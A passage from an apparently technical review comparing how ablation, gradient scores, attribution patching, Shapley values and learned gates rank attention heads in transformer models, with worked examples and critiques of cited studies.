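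The first experiment removed heads one at a time. In the encoder, eight of the 96 removals changed BLEU significantly (p < 0.01), and four of those eight raised it. The changes ranged from −0.53 to +0.24, from the intact model's 36.05. About one of the 96 tests would be expected to reach this threshold by chance.

They then pruned each model in steps of 10% of its heads, once in order of gradient score and once in order of the single-head ablation results. The gradient order was faster to compute and gave better pruned models. Using it, they could remove about 20% of the heads from the translation model and 40% from BERT with no noticeable loss. Performance dropped sharply when they removed more.

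The ablation order did worse than the gradient order, even though the ablation scores had the advantage of coming from the same test data that Michel and colleagues used to evaluate the pruned models. The gradient scores came from other data (for translation, the test sets of the four preceding years).

This evidence covers only pruned models. Michel and colleagues did not publish the correlation between the two rankings or the overlap between the heads removed under each, so the rankings may have differed in many places or in a few important ones.

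### Why an estimate can prune better than the measurement

Single-head ablation doesn't measure the effect of removing many heads at once, as pruning does. When Michel and colleagues reduced the last layer of translation-to-source attention to its single best head, BLEU fell by 13.56, even though most heads in the model made little difference when removed alone. This explains how pruning by an exact ablation ranking could work badly, but not why the gradient ranking did better, because gradients are also computed with every head present.

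Noise in measured accuracy could explain why gradient scores don't closely match the effect of removing a head. Suppose removing a head from BERT changes 100 answers on a validation set of 9,800 examples, and each change is equally likely to help or hurt. The net change then has a standard deviation of 10 answers, or 0.1 percentage points. If the true effects of most heads are smaller than that, their ranking by accuracy is largely due to chance. The gradient score uses the loss, which varies continuously, so every example contributes information even when the model's answer doesn't change.

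The sign of a head's effect may matter too. Ablation ranks the heads whose removal seemed to help lowest, so pruning removes them first. Some of those heads only looked harmful by chance, and others may be harmful only while certain other heads are present. Pruning by gradient score instead starts with heads that have little effect in either direction. This is a cautious choice when removing many heads at once, and it fits the bound from Choi and colleagues, in which the first-order part of the damage is at most the sum of the removed heads' gradient scores. However, it also tends to keep heads that really are harmful.

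Layer-wise normalisation could also explain some of the advantage, since Michel and colleagues do not mention applying it to the ablation scores. Normalising makes a layer less likely to lose nearly all its heads, which greatly reduced the translation model's performance.

The two rankings therefore differed in whether a head was removed, and also in the performance measure, the data, the treatment of signs and probably the normalisation. The result is good evidence that the gradient recipe works for pruning, but weak evidence about how well a derivative predicts the effect of removing a head. Testing that would require changing one of these things at a time.

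### Later pruning studies

A year later, Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, repeated the comparison on BERT-base with a third score that addresses saturation. Instead of taking the slope only at the trained setting, they scale all the attention weights in a layer from 0 up to their actual values and average the gradient along the way:

attribution of head h = Aₕ × average over α from 0 to 1 of ∂F(αA)/∂Aₕ

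Here A contains the attention weights of all heads in the layer, Aₕ contains those of head h, and F is the model's output for the right answer. The calculation gives an attribution for each pair of tokens, using 20 steps to approximate the average. A head's score is its largest attribution in each example, averaged over examples.

This method shrinks the heads in a layer together, so it can detect duplicates that the ordinary gradient score misses. Suppose the four heads of the invented model are in one layer and we apply the same averaging to their multipliers. When all four multipliers equal α, the derivative for head A is 10(1 − α), which averages 5. The scores for A, B, C and D are 5, 5, 4 and −2, the same as their Shapley values. The method would still miss duplicates in different layers.

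Hao and colleagues calculated all three scores on 200 held-out examples and pruned BERT on four classification datasets. Pruning by attention attribution worked much better than pruning by single-head accuracy differences, and about as well as pruning by gradient scores. The largest reported gap between attribution and gradients was on MultiNLI with 10% of the heads left. Accuracy there was about 60% for attribution and 40% for gradients, which is only slightly better than the roughly 33% expected from guessing among three labels.

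The poor result for accuracy differences is probably due more to the small sample than to ablation itself. With 200 examples, accuracy moves in steps of half a percentage point, so many of the 144 heads must have tied. Hao and colleagues report correlations between heads' scores, but these compare the same method on different datasets, so they do not show how closely attribution, gradient and ablation rankings agree.

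In *Why Can You Lay Off Heads?*, Chiang and Chen (2021) kept the gradient score and varied only the normalisation. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, which has 384 heads and is a successor to BERT, on four tasks with five random seeds each. They pruned it using either the raw scores or scores divided by their ℓ2 or ℓ1 norm within each layer. The ℓ1 norm is the plain sum here, since the scores are positive. Dividing by it kept the most performance at a given level of pruning.

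The choice of norm can change how heads in different layers rank against each other. Suppose one layer has 16 heads with equal scores, and another has two heads scoring 10 and 2 and fourteen scoring 0. With the ℓ2 norm, each of the equal heads gets 0.25 and the head that scored 2 gets 0.20. With the ℓ1 norm, the equal heads get 0.06 and the head that scored 2 gets 0.17, so it now ranks above all 16. Chiang and Chen conclude that ℓ1 normalisation reflects importance better. They again base this on a comparison of pruned models, and they did not check either version against ablation.

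They also measured how much fine-tuning had changed each head's attention pattern and correlated this change with the head's gradient score. The correlation was at most 0.10 on every task, so the heads whose attention changed most were not especially important by gradient score. This result does not compare gradient scores with the effect of removing heads. It is also not evidence that the scores are wrong, because a head can be essential to a task while using a pattern it learned before fine-tuning.

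For larger models, the comparison has often required too much computation. In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022) studied OPT-66B, which has 66 billion parameters and 4,608 attention heads. They removed each of the 64 feed-forward blocks (the parts of a layer that process each token separately) and measured the drop in accuracy. They judged this infeasible for the heads, so they used only gradient scores there. With 14 tasks and three prompt formats, removing each head in turn would have taken over 190,000 evaluations. Using the gradient ranking, they could remove about 70% of the heads with little loss in average accuracy. The ranking was therefore useful on a large model, but we can't tell from this study whether removing heads one at a time would have produced a similar one.

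### Correlations that the cited papers do not contain

A recent review gives figures for how closely gradient and ablation rankings agree, but the papers it cites do not support them. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, write that gradient-based scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.28 with ablation rankings across BERT's heads, compared with 0.35 for attention rollout (which multiplies attention matrices from successive layers) and 0.41 for integrated gradients. They add that top-ten lists shared three or four heads on average.

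The review attributes the 0.28 to Serrano and Smith (2019), but their paper, *Is Attention Interpretable?*, doesn't study BERT or rank attention heads. It examines text classifiers with a single set of attention weights over words or sentences, and tests how many of those weights must be set to zero to change the classifier's decision. Serrano and Smith found that removing weights using a gradient ranking often changed the decision after fewer removals than removing them in order of size. They list multi-headed attention among the variants they did not explore.

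For rollout, the review cites *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020). The paper reports Spearman correlations with an ablation method, but these compare rankings of input words, and the ablation replaces a word with an "unknown" token. Abnar and Zuidema averaged the attention over all heads in each layer, so their results contain no ranking of heads.

Kadem and Zheng give no source for the 0.41 or for the overlap of three to four heads. They also state that Michel and colleagues could remove 70–90% of BERT's heads with minimal loss, but Michel and colleagues reported up to 40%. The four figures may come from somewhere else, but without a known source they are not evidence about attention heads.

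### Attribution patching against activation patching

Usable correlations come from work on activation patching. A researcher runs a model on a clean prompt and on a corrupted one that changes the answer, copies one head's output from one run into the other, and measures the effect. Scoring every head this way takes a separate run for each. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

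estimated effect = (new output − old output) · ∂M/∂(old output)

M is the quantity of interest, such as the probability of the right answer. If M is the loss and the new output is zero, the formula gives minus the derivative of the loss with respect to the head's multiplier. The gradient score is therefore attribution patching that replaces the head's output with zeros and takes absolute values before averaging. The argument that training drives the average derivative to zero doesn't apply to patching, because M and the prompts usually differ from the training loss and data.

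Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, studied the errors of this estimate in the Pythia language models, which had up to 12 billion parameters. They scored each head's queries, keys, values and outputs separately at every token. Many components with large true effects, especially queries and keys, got low estimates because the attention weights were saturated. For example, if a key scores 8 points above its only rival, it gets 99.97% of the attention. A patch that makes the two scores equal cuts this to 50%, but the linear estimate, based on the starting slope, gives a fall of less than 0.3 percentage points. They fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the linear estimate only for the rest of the network. A head's output comes after its own attention weights, so scores based on outputs avoid the error from saturation in that head, though the output still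 affects attention in later layers.

Kramár and colleagues found a second kind of error, which occurs when a component's direct effect on the answer nearly cancels its indirect effect through later layers. For example, if the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total is 0.10. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% makes it −0.99, so the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. They reduce this error by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

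Kramár and colleagues judged each method by how many runs it took to find the components with the largest true effects, including the runs needed to check each candidate by actual patching. Attribution patching beat all the alternatives they tried, and the two corrections improved it further. This is evidence about the top of the ranking, and they don't report a correlation for heads. Checking the candidates removes heads whose gradient scores are too high, but it misses heads whose scores are far too low, because those heads never become candidates. They patched random groups of the remaining components to estimate how large such a miss could be.

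Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, do give figures for heads. Their task was to complete abstract patterns such as AAABAAA, where the next item is B. In Llama-3.1-70B, which has 5,120 heads, they put each head's average output on clean prompts into runs on corrupted prompts and measured the gain in the probability of the right answer. They then estimated the same gains by attribution patching:

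| Measure of agreement | Result | Expected for unrelated rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation of effects | 0.983 | 0 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.60 | 0 |
| Top-20 overlap | 95% | 0.4% |
| Top-50 overlap | 90% | 1% |
| Top-150 overlap | 91% | 3% |

The Spearman correlation is probably lower because it depends mostly on the thousands of lower-ranked heads, and if most effects are close to zero, small estimation errors can easily change the order of these heads. Pinier and colleagues conclude that attribution patching is good enough to select the top heads, but that the two methods' full rankings are not interchangeable. They compared the methods on one model and one task. They also used the same trials for both methods, so shared noise may have raised the agreement somewhat.

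Gradient scores that match patching well may match removal less well, because patching restores a head's clean output in a corrupted run, while removal deletes it from a clean one. Pinier and colleagues set the outputs of the top-ranked heads to zero on clean prompts. Accuracy in Llama-3.1-70B fell from 71.5% to below the 25% expected from guessing after they removed 125 heads, or 2.4% of the total. The model's accuracy therefore depended on the heads with the largest patching effects as a group, but this result doesn't show that removing heads one at a time would rank them in the same order.

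Agreement also varies between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) made the comparison on two models that control robots, using the attention output of whole layers instead of single heads. The Spearman correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.972 in GR00T N1.7 but 0.097 in π0.5, which is not significantly different from zero. Instructions with reversed directions, such as "left" for "right", caused part of the failure. At several layers of π0.5, the gradient estimate was near zero where the effect measured by patching was strongly negative. Without these instructions, the correlation rose only to 0.251. Replacing a whole layer's attention output is a bigger change than replacing one head's, so a linear estimate might be less accurate for layers. But this can't be the only reason, because the estimates for GR00T N1.7 were also for whole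 layers and closely matched the measured ranking.

One check for curvature that needs little compute is to take the gradient on both the clean run and the corrupted run. If the model were linear between them, the two estimates would have the same size. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) ran this check on a model that takes images and text, and found that the top heads were largely the same with either gradient. But matching gradients don't prove that the estimate is right, because the function could be flat at both ends and steep in between.

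Gradients should be most reliable for small changes. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (Maka, Semerci and colleagues, 2026) compared gradient-based head scores with the effect of increasing a head's attention between particular words. It reports that the two aligned in three translation models and two language directions. This supports using gradients to predict the effect of adjusting a head, but removing a head is a much larger change.

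### Different ways of removing a head

The measured effect of removing a head, used so far as the standard for judging gradient scores, depends on what replaces the head's output. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage a replacement can do. Deletion is the loss of information the head carried about the input, and spoofing is the damage from false or inconsistent information in the replacement.

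Suppose a head's only function is to pass on which of two equally likely answers is right. Without that information, the model can do no better than give each answer a probability of 50%, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If we instead replace the head's output with its output on another random input, the model will give the wrong answer a probability of 100% half of the time, so its average loss will be infinite. Both procedures remove the same information, and the loss above 0.69 is due to spoofing, in which the replacement passes on the wrong answer.

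Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which replaces a head's output with the constant that gives the lowest average loss. A random replacement drawn independently of the input cannot do better, because its expected loss is an average of the losses from different constants. The effect under optimal ablation is therefore never larger than under zero, mean or resample ablation, and they attribute the excess in those methods entirely to spoofing.

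They compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For each of 156 components (144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward blocks), they measured how far the loss rose relative to the intact model's own predictions. They also used counterfactual ablation, which replaces the component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. This preserves most of the context, so it should cause less spoofing than the usual methods, but each task needs a specially designed pair of sentences.

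| What replaces the output | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Mean rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.590 | 0.0584 |
| Average output on the task | 0.825 | 0.0405 |
| Output on a random other input | 0.828 | 0.0559 |
| Best constant | 0.907 | 0.0035 |
| Output on the sentence with new names | 1 | 0.0296 |

The choice of ablation type affects both which components appear to matter and how much damage is measured. For the median component, the effect under optimal ablation was 11% of the effect under zero ablation and 33% of the effect under mean ablation. By Li and Janson's account, most of the effect measured by the usual methods is therefore spoofing. Counterfactual ablation is also imperfect, because it can leave some useful information in place and a different choice of sentence pairs could change the ranking.

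The usual gradient score approximates zero ablation, which had the lowest correlation in the table. On this task, even a gradient score that reproduced the zero-ablation ranking exactly would have had a correlation of only 0.59 with counterfactual ablation. The attribution-patching formula accepts any replacement for a head's output, not only zeros. A head's estimates for zero and mean ablation differ by its average output times the gradient, so the choice matters most for heads that add a large, nearly constant amount whatever the input is. Zero ablation removes both that constant and the variation around it, while mean ablation removes only the variation.

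The choice of ablation can reverse a conclusion about a head, as one example from Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, shows. A feature in its layer 12 (a pattern of activity that a separate network extracted from the layer's output) responds when a word or phrase repeats. Replacing the output of head 3 in that layer with zeros lowers the feature's activity by 57%, which suggests that the head drives the feature. Replacing the output with its average instead raises the activity by 7%. The example covers a single feature in one layer and does not measure the model's performance.

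Optimal ablation takes more computation than zero or mean ablation because it requires finding the best constant for every component. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate circuits in language models, starts from the component's average output and adjusts it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps. The resulting score is specific to the task, since the best constant for one set of sentences may not be the best for another.

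Activation patching results similarly depend on how the researcher corrupts the prompt. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) examined a task in which GPT-2 small must complete a date range with a year later than the starting year. It reports that random noise and token replacement picked out mostly different heads, with only two clearly in common. Token replacement found several heads that earlier work on the task had also identified. Attribution patching could closely match the results from either kind of corruption and still look wrong when compared with the other.

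Patching and ablation can also disagree about where a model performs a function. TabPFN, a transformer for tabular data, has three heads in each layer. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, ablation had its largest effects for the first two head positions at layers 12 and 13, and patching pointed to the same layers. For the third position, ablation had its largest effect at layer 0, but patching restored the most performance at layer 6. Both results can be correct, because the model may need the layer-0 head to process any input, while the layer-6 head carries more of the specific information that the corruption destroyed.

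## Do Shapley values rank heads differently from gradient scores?

Held and Yang's study of a multilingual model is the main comparison of the two methods. Removing the few heads with negative Shapley values raised accuracy more than removing the same number of heads with the lowest gradient scores. When more heads were pruned, the Shapley order was ahead by only 0.6 percentage points on average. These results compare pruned models, and neither the 2022 preprint nor the 2023 published version gives a correlation or an overlap between the two rankings, so we don't know how much the rankings themselves differ.

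### Estimating the values

Held and Yang used XLM-R Base, a multilingual relative of BERT with 144 heads. They fine-tuned it on English data only, then tested it in other languages. The tasks were XNLI, a version of MultiNLI in 15 languages, and labelling words with their part of speech in 13 languages.

In their version of the Shapley game, the value of a set of heads S is

V(S) = accuracy with only the heads in S − accuracy with no heads

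Subtracting the accuracy with no heads gives the empty set a value of zero. The subtracted accuracy cancels out in any comparison of two sets, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Held and Yang scored the heads separately for each language.

They estimate the values by Monte Carlo sampling, in which each random order of removal gives one sample of a head's contribution.

A stopping rule from research on multi-armed bandits (problems of dividing a limited number of trials among several options) decides when a head has enough samples. After t samples with standard deviation σ, the error of the average is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

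σ√(2 log(3/δ)/t) + 3R log(3/δ)/t

Held and Yang set the range R to 1 and δ to 0.1, and stop sampling a head once this bound falls below the absolute value of the head's average. With these settings, the second term is about 10.2/t. A head that changes accuracy by 1 percentage point needs over 1,000 samples even if all its samples are equal, and a head that changes it by 0.1 points needs over 10,000.

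When sampling stops, the error bound can be almost as large as the estimate, so two helpful heads with estimates of 3 and 4 points could easily be ranked in the wrong order.

### What truncation changes

To see what stopping each random order at half the heads does to the estimate, we can group a head's contributions by how many other heads are present:

φₕ = (1/N) × Σ over k from 0 to N − 1 of (average gain from adding h to k other heads)

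The Shapley value gives equal weight to every possible number of missing heads, so about half of a head's value comes from networks that have lost more than half of their heads. Truncation discards that half. The full Shapley value measures a head's effect with about 72 of the other heads missing on average, compared with about 36 for the truncated estimate and none for single-head ablation. The truncated estimate therefore measures something in between the Shapley value and ablation.

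Truncation matters most for heads with backups. Suppose a large network has m interchangeable heads, any one of which is enough to raise accuracy by 10 points. Removing one of them lowers accuracy only if the other m − 1 are already gone. When a fraction u of all heads is missing, this has probability of about u^(m − 1), so the expected drop is about 10u^(m − 1) points. Averaging this drop over u from 0 to 1 gives the full Shapley value, 10/m. Averaging from 0 to ½ gives the truncated value, which is smaller by a factor of 2^(m − 1).

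| Interchangeable heads | Ablation score | Truncated Shapley value | Full Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.8 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.3 | 2.5 |

As in the four-head model, truncation can therefore move a pair of duplicates below a head without a backup.

Truncation also means that the scores of all heads no longer sum to the model's total performance. Held and Yang criticise gradient scores for this same failing. In the table, the truncated Shapley values of the two duplicates sum to 5 points instead of 10. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) proves that leave-one-out scores, which include single-head ablation, cannot be Shapley values except in a degenerate case. As truncation brings the estimate closer to ablation, the estimate becomes less like a Shapley value.

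### Removing only the harmful heads

On XNLI, Held and Yang found between four and nine heads per language with negative Shapley values. They removed these heads without further training. For comparison, they removed the same number of heads in two other ways, by lowest gradient score and at random. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the languages.

| Task and language | Heads removed | Intact model | Random | Gradient score | Shapley value |
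|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI, English | 4 | 84.1 | 81.5 | 84.3 | 85.1 |
| XNLI, Greek | 4 | 75.4 | 71.3 | 72.8 | 76.3 |
| XNLI, Swahili | 5 | 63.4 | 63.5 | 63.1 | 63.8 |
| XNLI, Thai | 7 | 70.6 | 67.4 | 70.7 | 73.3 |
| XNLI, Chinese | 9 | 73.5 | 70.8 | 77.2 | 77.2 |
| Parts of speech, Arabic | 4 | 75.1 | 74.3 | 75.1 | 76.6 |
| Parts of speech, Urdu | 4 | 67.3 | 67.5 | 67.3 | 69.5 |
| Parts of speech, Chinese | 18 | 50.2 | 55.3 | 48.9 | 62.6 |

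Across all 15 XNLI languages, accuracy rose by an average of 1.6 points with Shapley values and 0.4 points with gradient scores. The improvement was statistically significant in 12 languages for Shapley values and in three for gradient scores. In part-of-speech tagging, only six of the 13 languages had any heads with negative Shapley values. Removing those heads raised accuracy in the six languages by an average of 3.4 points, while using the gradient order didn't improve accuracy in any of them.

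Held and Yang attribute the difference to sign: because the gradient score is an absolute value, pruning by it tends to keep harmful heads.

The Chinese part-of-speech result fits this explanation well. Removing 18 random heads raised accuracy by 5.1 points, even though a random set would include only about two of the 18 harmful heads on average. Removing the 18 heads with the lowest gradient scores lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. Gradient scores did worse than random choice here probably because they rank the harmful heads too high for them to be removed.

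Sign can't explain every result, though. On XNLI in Chinese, removing heads in gradient order improved accuracy as much as removing them in Shapley order, so some heads with low gradient scores were harmful, at least as a group. In Greek, removing the four heads with the lowest gradient scores lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, so those heads were useful together. Saturation or backup heads could explain why their scores were low.

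The comparison also favours Shapley values because they determined how many heads to remove. The gradient order might have done better with a different number. More importantly, Held and Yang did not test another signed score, although their pruning procedure would work with one. Single-head ablation is signed and needs much less computation. If it had found the same harmful heads, the advantage of Shapley values would come from keeping the sign, and averaging over thousands of random subsets would have added little.

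A gradient ranking can get the sign of a few heads wrong and still correlate strongly with a Shapley ranking. Suppose the two rankings of 144 heads matched exactly, except that the gradient ranking moved the six harmful heads from the bottom to the top. The Spearman correlation would still be 0.76, but the two rankings would share none of their bottom six heads. The pruning results are consistent with a correlation this high or a much lower one.

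### Removing most of the heads

Held and Yang then pruned the model on XNLI in the order each ranking gave, until no heads were left. Averaged over all pruning levels, the truncated Shapley order scored 0.6 points higher than the gradient order and 5.8 points higher than random removal. Its biggest lead over the gradient order was 12.2 points, when 44% of the model's capacity, or about 63 heads, remained. Once more than 80% of the heads were gone, the gradient order scored higher, although neither model did much better than guessing. These figures are the same in both versions of the paper.

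Shapley values led by only 0.6 points on average, compared with a peak of 12.2, so the two orders must have performed similarly, or the gradient order better, over much of the range. Testing only the 44% level would have made Shapley values look far better than they were overall.

Held and Yang also pruned heads using plain Monte Carlo estimates, without truncation or the stopping rule. The truncated order beat the plain Monte Carlo order by 1.6 points on average and by 15.1 points at 44% of capacity. By subtraction, the gradient order also beat plain Monte Carlo, by about 1.0 point on average and 2.9 points at 44%. So pruning by estimates of the true Shapley value worked worse than pruning by gradient scores, and only the modified estimates worked better.

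One possible reason is noise, if the plain estimates came from too few samples. Another is that the full Shapley value gives a lot of weight to badly damaged networks. If a model with 20 heads performs at chance, we learn little from adding a 21st about what that head does in a working model. Held and Yang always used truncation and the stopping rule together, so their results don't show which of the two methods helped.

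### Consistency across runs and languages

The estimates gave the same set of negative heads in three separate runs. This shows that the sampling was sufficient to identify the harmful heads, but new examples might have produced a different set. The accuracy gains are better evidence on that point, because Held and Yang measured them on separate test data.

The reported Spearman correlations between the head rankings for different languages are also high, except for Swahili. Head 5 in layer 6 was among the two most harmful heads in all 14 other languages but had a positive value in Swahili. Removing the heads that were harmful in English from the model for every language raised XNLI accuracy by 1.6 points on average, the same as choosing the heads for each language separately. These correlations compare one method across languages, so they show that the method is fairly reliable but not that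 it agrees with gradient scores.

The top of the ranking may be less stable than the bottom. In the 2022 preprint, Held and Yang found two heads in the top 20 for every language, with head 8 in layer 4 ranked higher. In the published version there are four such heads, led by head 9 in layer 2. The pruning accuracies are identical in both. The preprint also describes sampling a head until its value is confidently positive, whereas the published version describes stopping once the sign is clear in either direction. Held and Yang don't explain why the top heads changed.

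This matters for studies that reuse the estimator to find important heads. Fekete and Bjerva (2024), in *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, applied it to BERT and RoBERTa, which have 144 heads each, on 67 grammatical constructions. They computed the scores from only 100 sentence pairs per construction, so accuracy moved in steps of one percentage point. Removing the ten highest-ranked heads still lowered accuracy considerably, and related constructions often had similar scores across the heads. The scores therefore contain information about which heads matter for grammar, but their exact order is doubtful. The main experiments don't compare the scores with a gradient ranking.

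Removing a fixed share of heads at random gives scores similar to the truncated Shapley value and takes less compute. In *Beyond Head Importance*, Yang, Liu and Nie (2026) removed a random quarter of the 384 heads in each of four video models, 3,000 times per ranking, and scored each head by the average loss of accuracy over the trials that removed it. Since every trial removes the same number of heads, this ranks them roughly by their effect when a quarter of the heads are missing. Held and Yang's truncation also removes a quarter of the heads on average.

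The rankings for recognising actions and recognising objects had Spearman correlations of 0.17 to 0.61, depending on the model. They shared between 34 and 57 of their top 96 heads, compared with 24 expected by chance. A Shapley ranking and a gradient ranking computed on different tasks could therefore disagree substantially just because the tasks differ.

### Other scores with the same name

Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, ranks heads by a "truncated Shapley value" that doesn't use the model's performance at all. It starts from the sequence of positions that a head attends to most in each of 500 maths problems:

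score of head i = Hᵢ + ½ × Σ over other heads j in the layer of I(i; j)

Hᵢ, the entropy of these sequences across the problems, measures how much they vary. I(i; j), the mutual information between two heads, measures how much you can learn about one head's sequence from the other's. A head that produced the same sequence every time would score 0, even if it were useful. "Truncated" here means leaving out interactions among three or more heads, whereas Held and Yang leave out small networks.

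The formula also has a sign error. When the value of a set of heads is their joint entropy, the interaction between two heads is −I(i; j), because shared information counts only once. The score should therefore subtract the mutual information instead of adding it. Suppose heads X and Y are identical, head Z is independent of them, and each has an entropy of 2 bits. The true Shapley values of X, Y and Z are 1, 1 and 2, but the published formula gives 3, 3 and 2, which ranks the redundant heads above Z.

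In Bouchaffra's data, nearly every pair of heads in BERT's first layer had a mutual information of about 6.215, which Bouchaffra interprets as high redundancy. But 6.215 is the natural logarithm of 500, the number of examples. The calculation gives this value whenever every head produces a different sequence for every example, even if the heads are unrelated.

Pruning 20% of GPT-2's heads by this score raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 28.4 to 33.4, while random pruning raised it to about 38.0. The score may therefore contain some useful information, but Bouchaffra did not compare it with gradients or with Shapley values based on performance.

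Other studies compute Shapley values for heads as inputs to a separate classifier. In *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026), the classifier predicts whether a language model's answer is correct. A high value means the head helps predict errors, but it may not cause them. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) also takes Shapley values from a classifier, then sets the selected heads to zero to test whether they affect the model's output.

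### Vision transformers

For image models, *Head-CRP*, a set of slides from Masaryk University in Brno, defines Shapley, gradient and occlusion scores for the same 72 heads. Occlusion is single-head ablation with zeros, measured by the model's output for one class on one image. The Shapley method is KernelSHAP, which runs the model with many random subsets of heads and fits a linear formula:

output with the heads in S ≈ output with no heads + Σ over heads h in S of φₕ

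The fitted φₕ are the Shapley values when subsets of different sizes are given the right weights. The method samples very small and nearly complete subsets most often. With 72 heads, it draws a subset of one head about 18 times as often as a subset of 36 heads. Held and Yang's truncation would discard the very small subsets.

The slides also define integrated gradients, which apply the same averaging as Hao and colleagues' attribution method, but to the outputs of all the heads at once. If the model's output were linear in each head's multiplier with the others fixed, integrated gradients would equal the Shapley values, and the ordinary signed gradient score would equal occlusion. The methods in each pair should therefore agree most closely with each other, but the slides include no correlations or overlaps that would test this. The top heads in the slides are those with the largest absolute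 scores, even for KernelSHAP. This removes the distinction between helpful and harmful heads that Held and Yang relied on.

Published comparisons in vision transformers mostly score parts of the image instead of heads. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (2022) compares Shapley values with leave-one-out and gradient scores for image patches. One test measures the model's confidence as the patches ranked most important are removed, so a lower score is better. On a set of photographs, Shapley values scored 0.691 and leave-one-out scored 0.917. The two methods ranked the patches differently, but this may not hold for heads, which may have a different kind of redundancy.

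*WISH* (2026) compares rankings of heads in models that combine images and text. Its approximate score and exact removal produced nearly identical rankings for each object word. But both measure the effect at the head's own layer, before later layers can compensate for the missing head. That makes close agreement easier to achieve than in a comparison with Shapley values, which depend on how the whole network responds.

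## Do learned gates keep the heads that other methods rank highest?

Learned gates keep some of the heads that other methods rank highest. On GPT-2 small, a learned selection of about 28 heads shared about 17 with a list based on activation patching, while unrelated lists would share about five by chance. Most other studies of gates compare pruned models or groups of heads, so they don't report how many individual heads the methods share. Some also retrain the model while choosing the heads, so their gates apply to a different model from the one in which other methods rank heads. Gates can also select different heads when they are trained again with a new random seed.

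### How gates are trained

The gates of Voita and colleagues are random. Training adjusts one number per head, log α, and each batch of examples gets a new draw of the gate g:

s = σ((log u − log(1 − u) + log α) / β)

g = s stretched from the range 0 to 1 to a slightly wider range, then cut off at 0 and 1

Here u is a uniform random number between 0 and 1, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) uses gates of the same kind with β = 0.66 and a stretched range of −0.1 to 1.1. With these settings and log α = 0, the gate is exactly 0 in 17% of draws, exactly 1 in another 17%, and between the two in the rest. At log α = 5, it is exactly 1 in 97% of draws.

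The update to log α depends on ∂L/∂g, the same derivative that the gradient score uses. The gradient score computes this derivative with every head present and drops its sign. Gate training keeps the sign and recomputes the derivative at every step. So if two heads are duplicates and one's gate closes, gate training keeps the other, as a recomputed gradient ranking would.

Training the weights along with the gates can change the ranking, because the remaining heads can learn the functions of the heads that are removed. In the four-head model, head C alone scores 4 points with frozen weights. With trainable weights, C might also learn the function of the duplicates, A and B, and score 10 or more. The gates could then close both A and B, although these two heads have the highest Shapley values in the original model. Both rankings could be correct, since the Shapley values describe the original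 model and the gates describe the retrained one.

### Surviving heads in a translation model

Voita and colleagues put gates on the 48 encoder heads of an English-to-Russian model and trained them together with the encoder's weights. They kept the decoder (the half that writes the translation) fixed so that it could not take over the functions of the pruned heads. Four heads were enough to stay within 0.25 BLEU of the full model on film subtitles, and ten were enough to stay within 0.15 BLEU on the harder WMT data, which comes from a machine translation competition.

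Before pruning, they had looked for heads with one of three functions:

- A positional head gives its largest weight to the same relative position, such as the previous word, at least 90% of the time.
- A syntactic head links words in a particular grammatical relation, such as a verb and its subject, at least 10% more accurately than a guess based on the most common distance between them.
- A rare-word head points to the least frequent words in the sentence. They found one in the first layer of every model.

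When the subtitle model had 17 heads left, they still performed all of these functions. The paper concludes that specialised heads are pruned last.

The result concerns functions, though, and a function can remain after the head that first performed it is pruned. Voita and colleagues relabelled the heads in each pruned model and saw functions "drift" as the number of heads fell. For example, some positional heads began to track grammatical relations as well.

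Some functions could also survive by chance. A random selection of 17 of the 48 heads would include any particular head 35% of the time. If five heads had the same function, it would include at least one of them about 90% of the time. The survival of the single rare-word head is therefore better evidence against chance than the survival of a grammatical relation that several heads tracked. The paper also scores the heads by confidence and relevance before pruning, but it doesn't report how either score correlates with survival.

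Gates keep the same kind of attention that other methods find important. When Voita and colleagues put gates on all 144 heads of the WMT model, training kept 14 encoder heads, 31 heads for attention within the translation and 30 for attention from the translation to the source, with no loss of BLEU. Li and colleagues used different gates on a German-to-English model with 72 heads, and no encoder heads remained once fewer than 16 heads were left. Michel and colleagues found that pruning attention from the translation to the source did the most harm. These three results come from different models and concern groups of heads rather than individual heads.

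### Learned scores and gradient scores on frozen models

Li and colleagues replaced the penalty with a fixed number of heads, K. Each head has a trainable weight w, which acts as its importance score. In each training step, the method adds random noise to the weights and picks the K heads with the highest totals. Picking is all or nothing and has no useful derivative, so they approximate it with K rounds of a softmax, a function that turns scores into positive shares that sum to 1:

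share of head h in round k = exp(rₕ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/τ)

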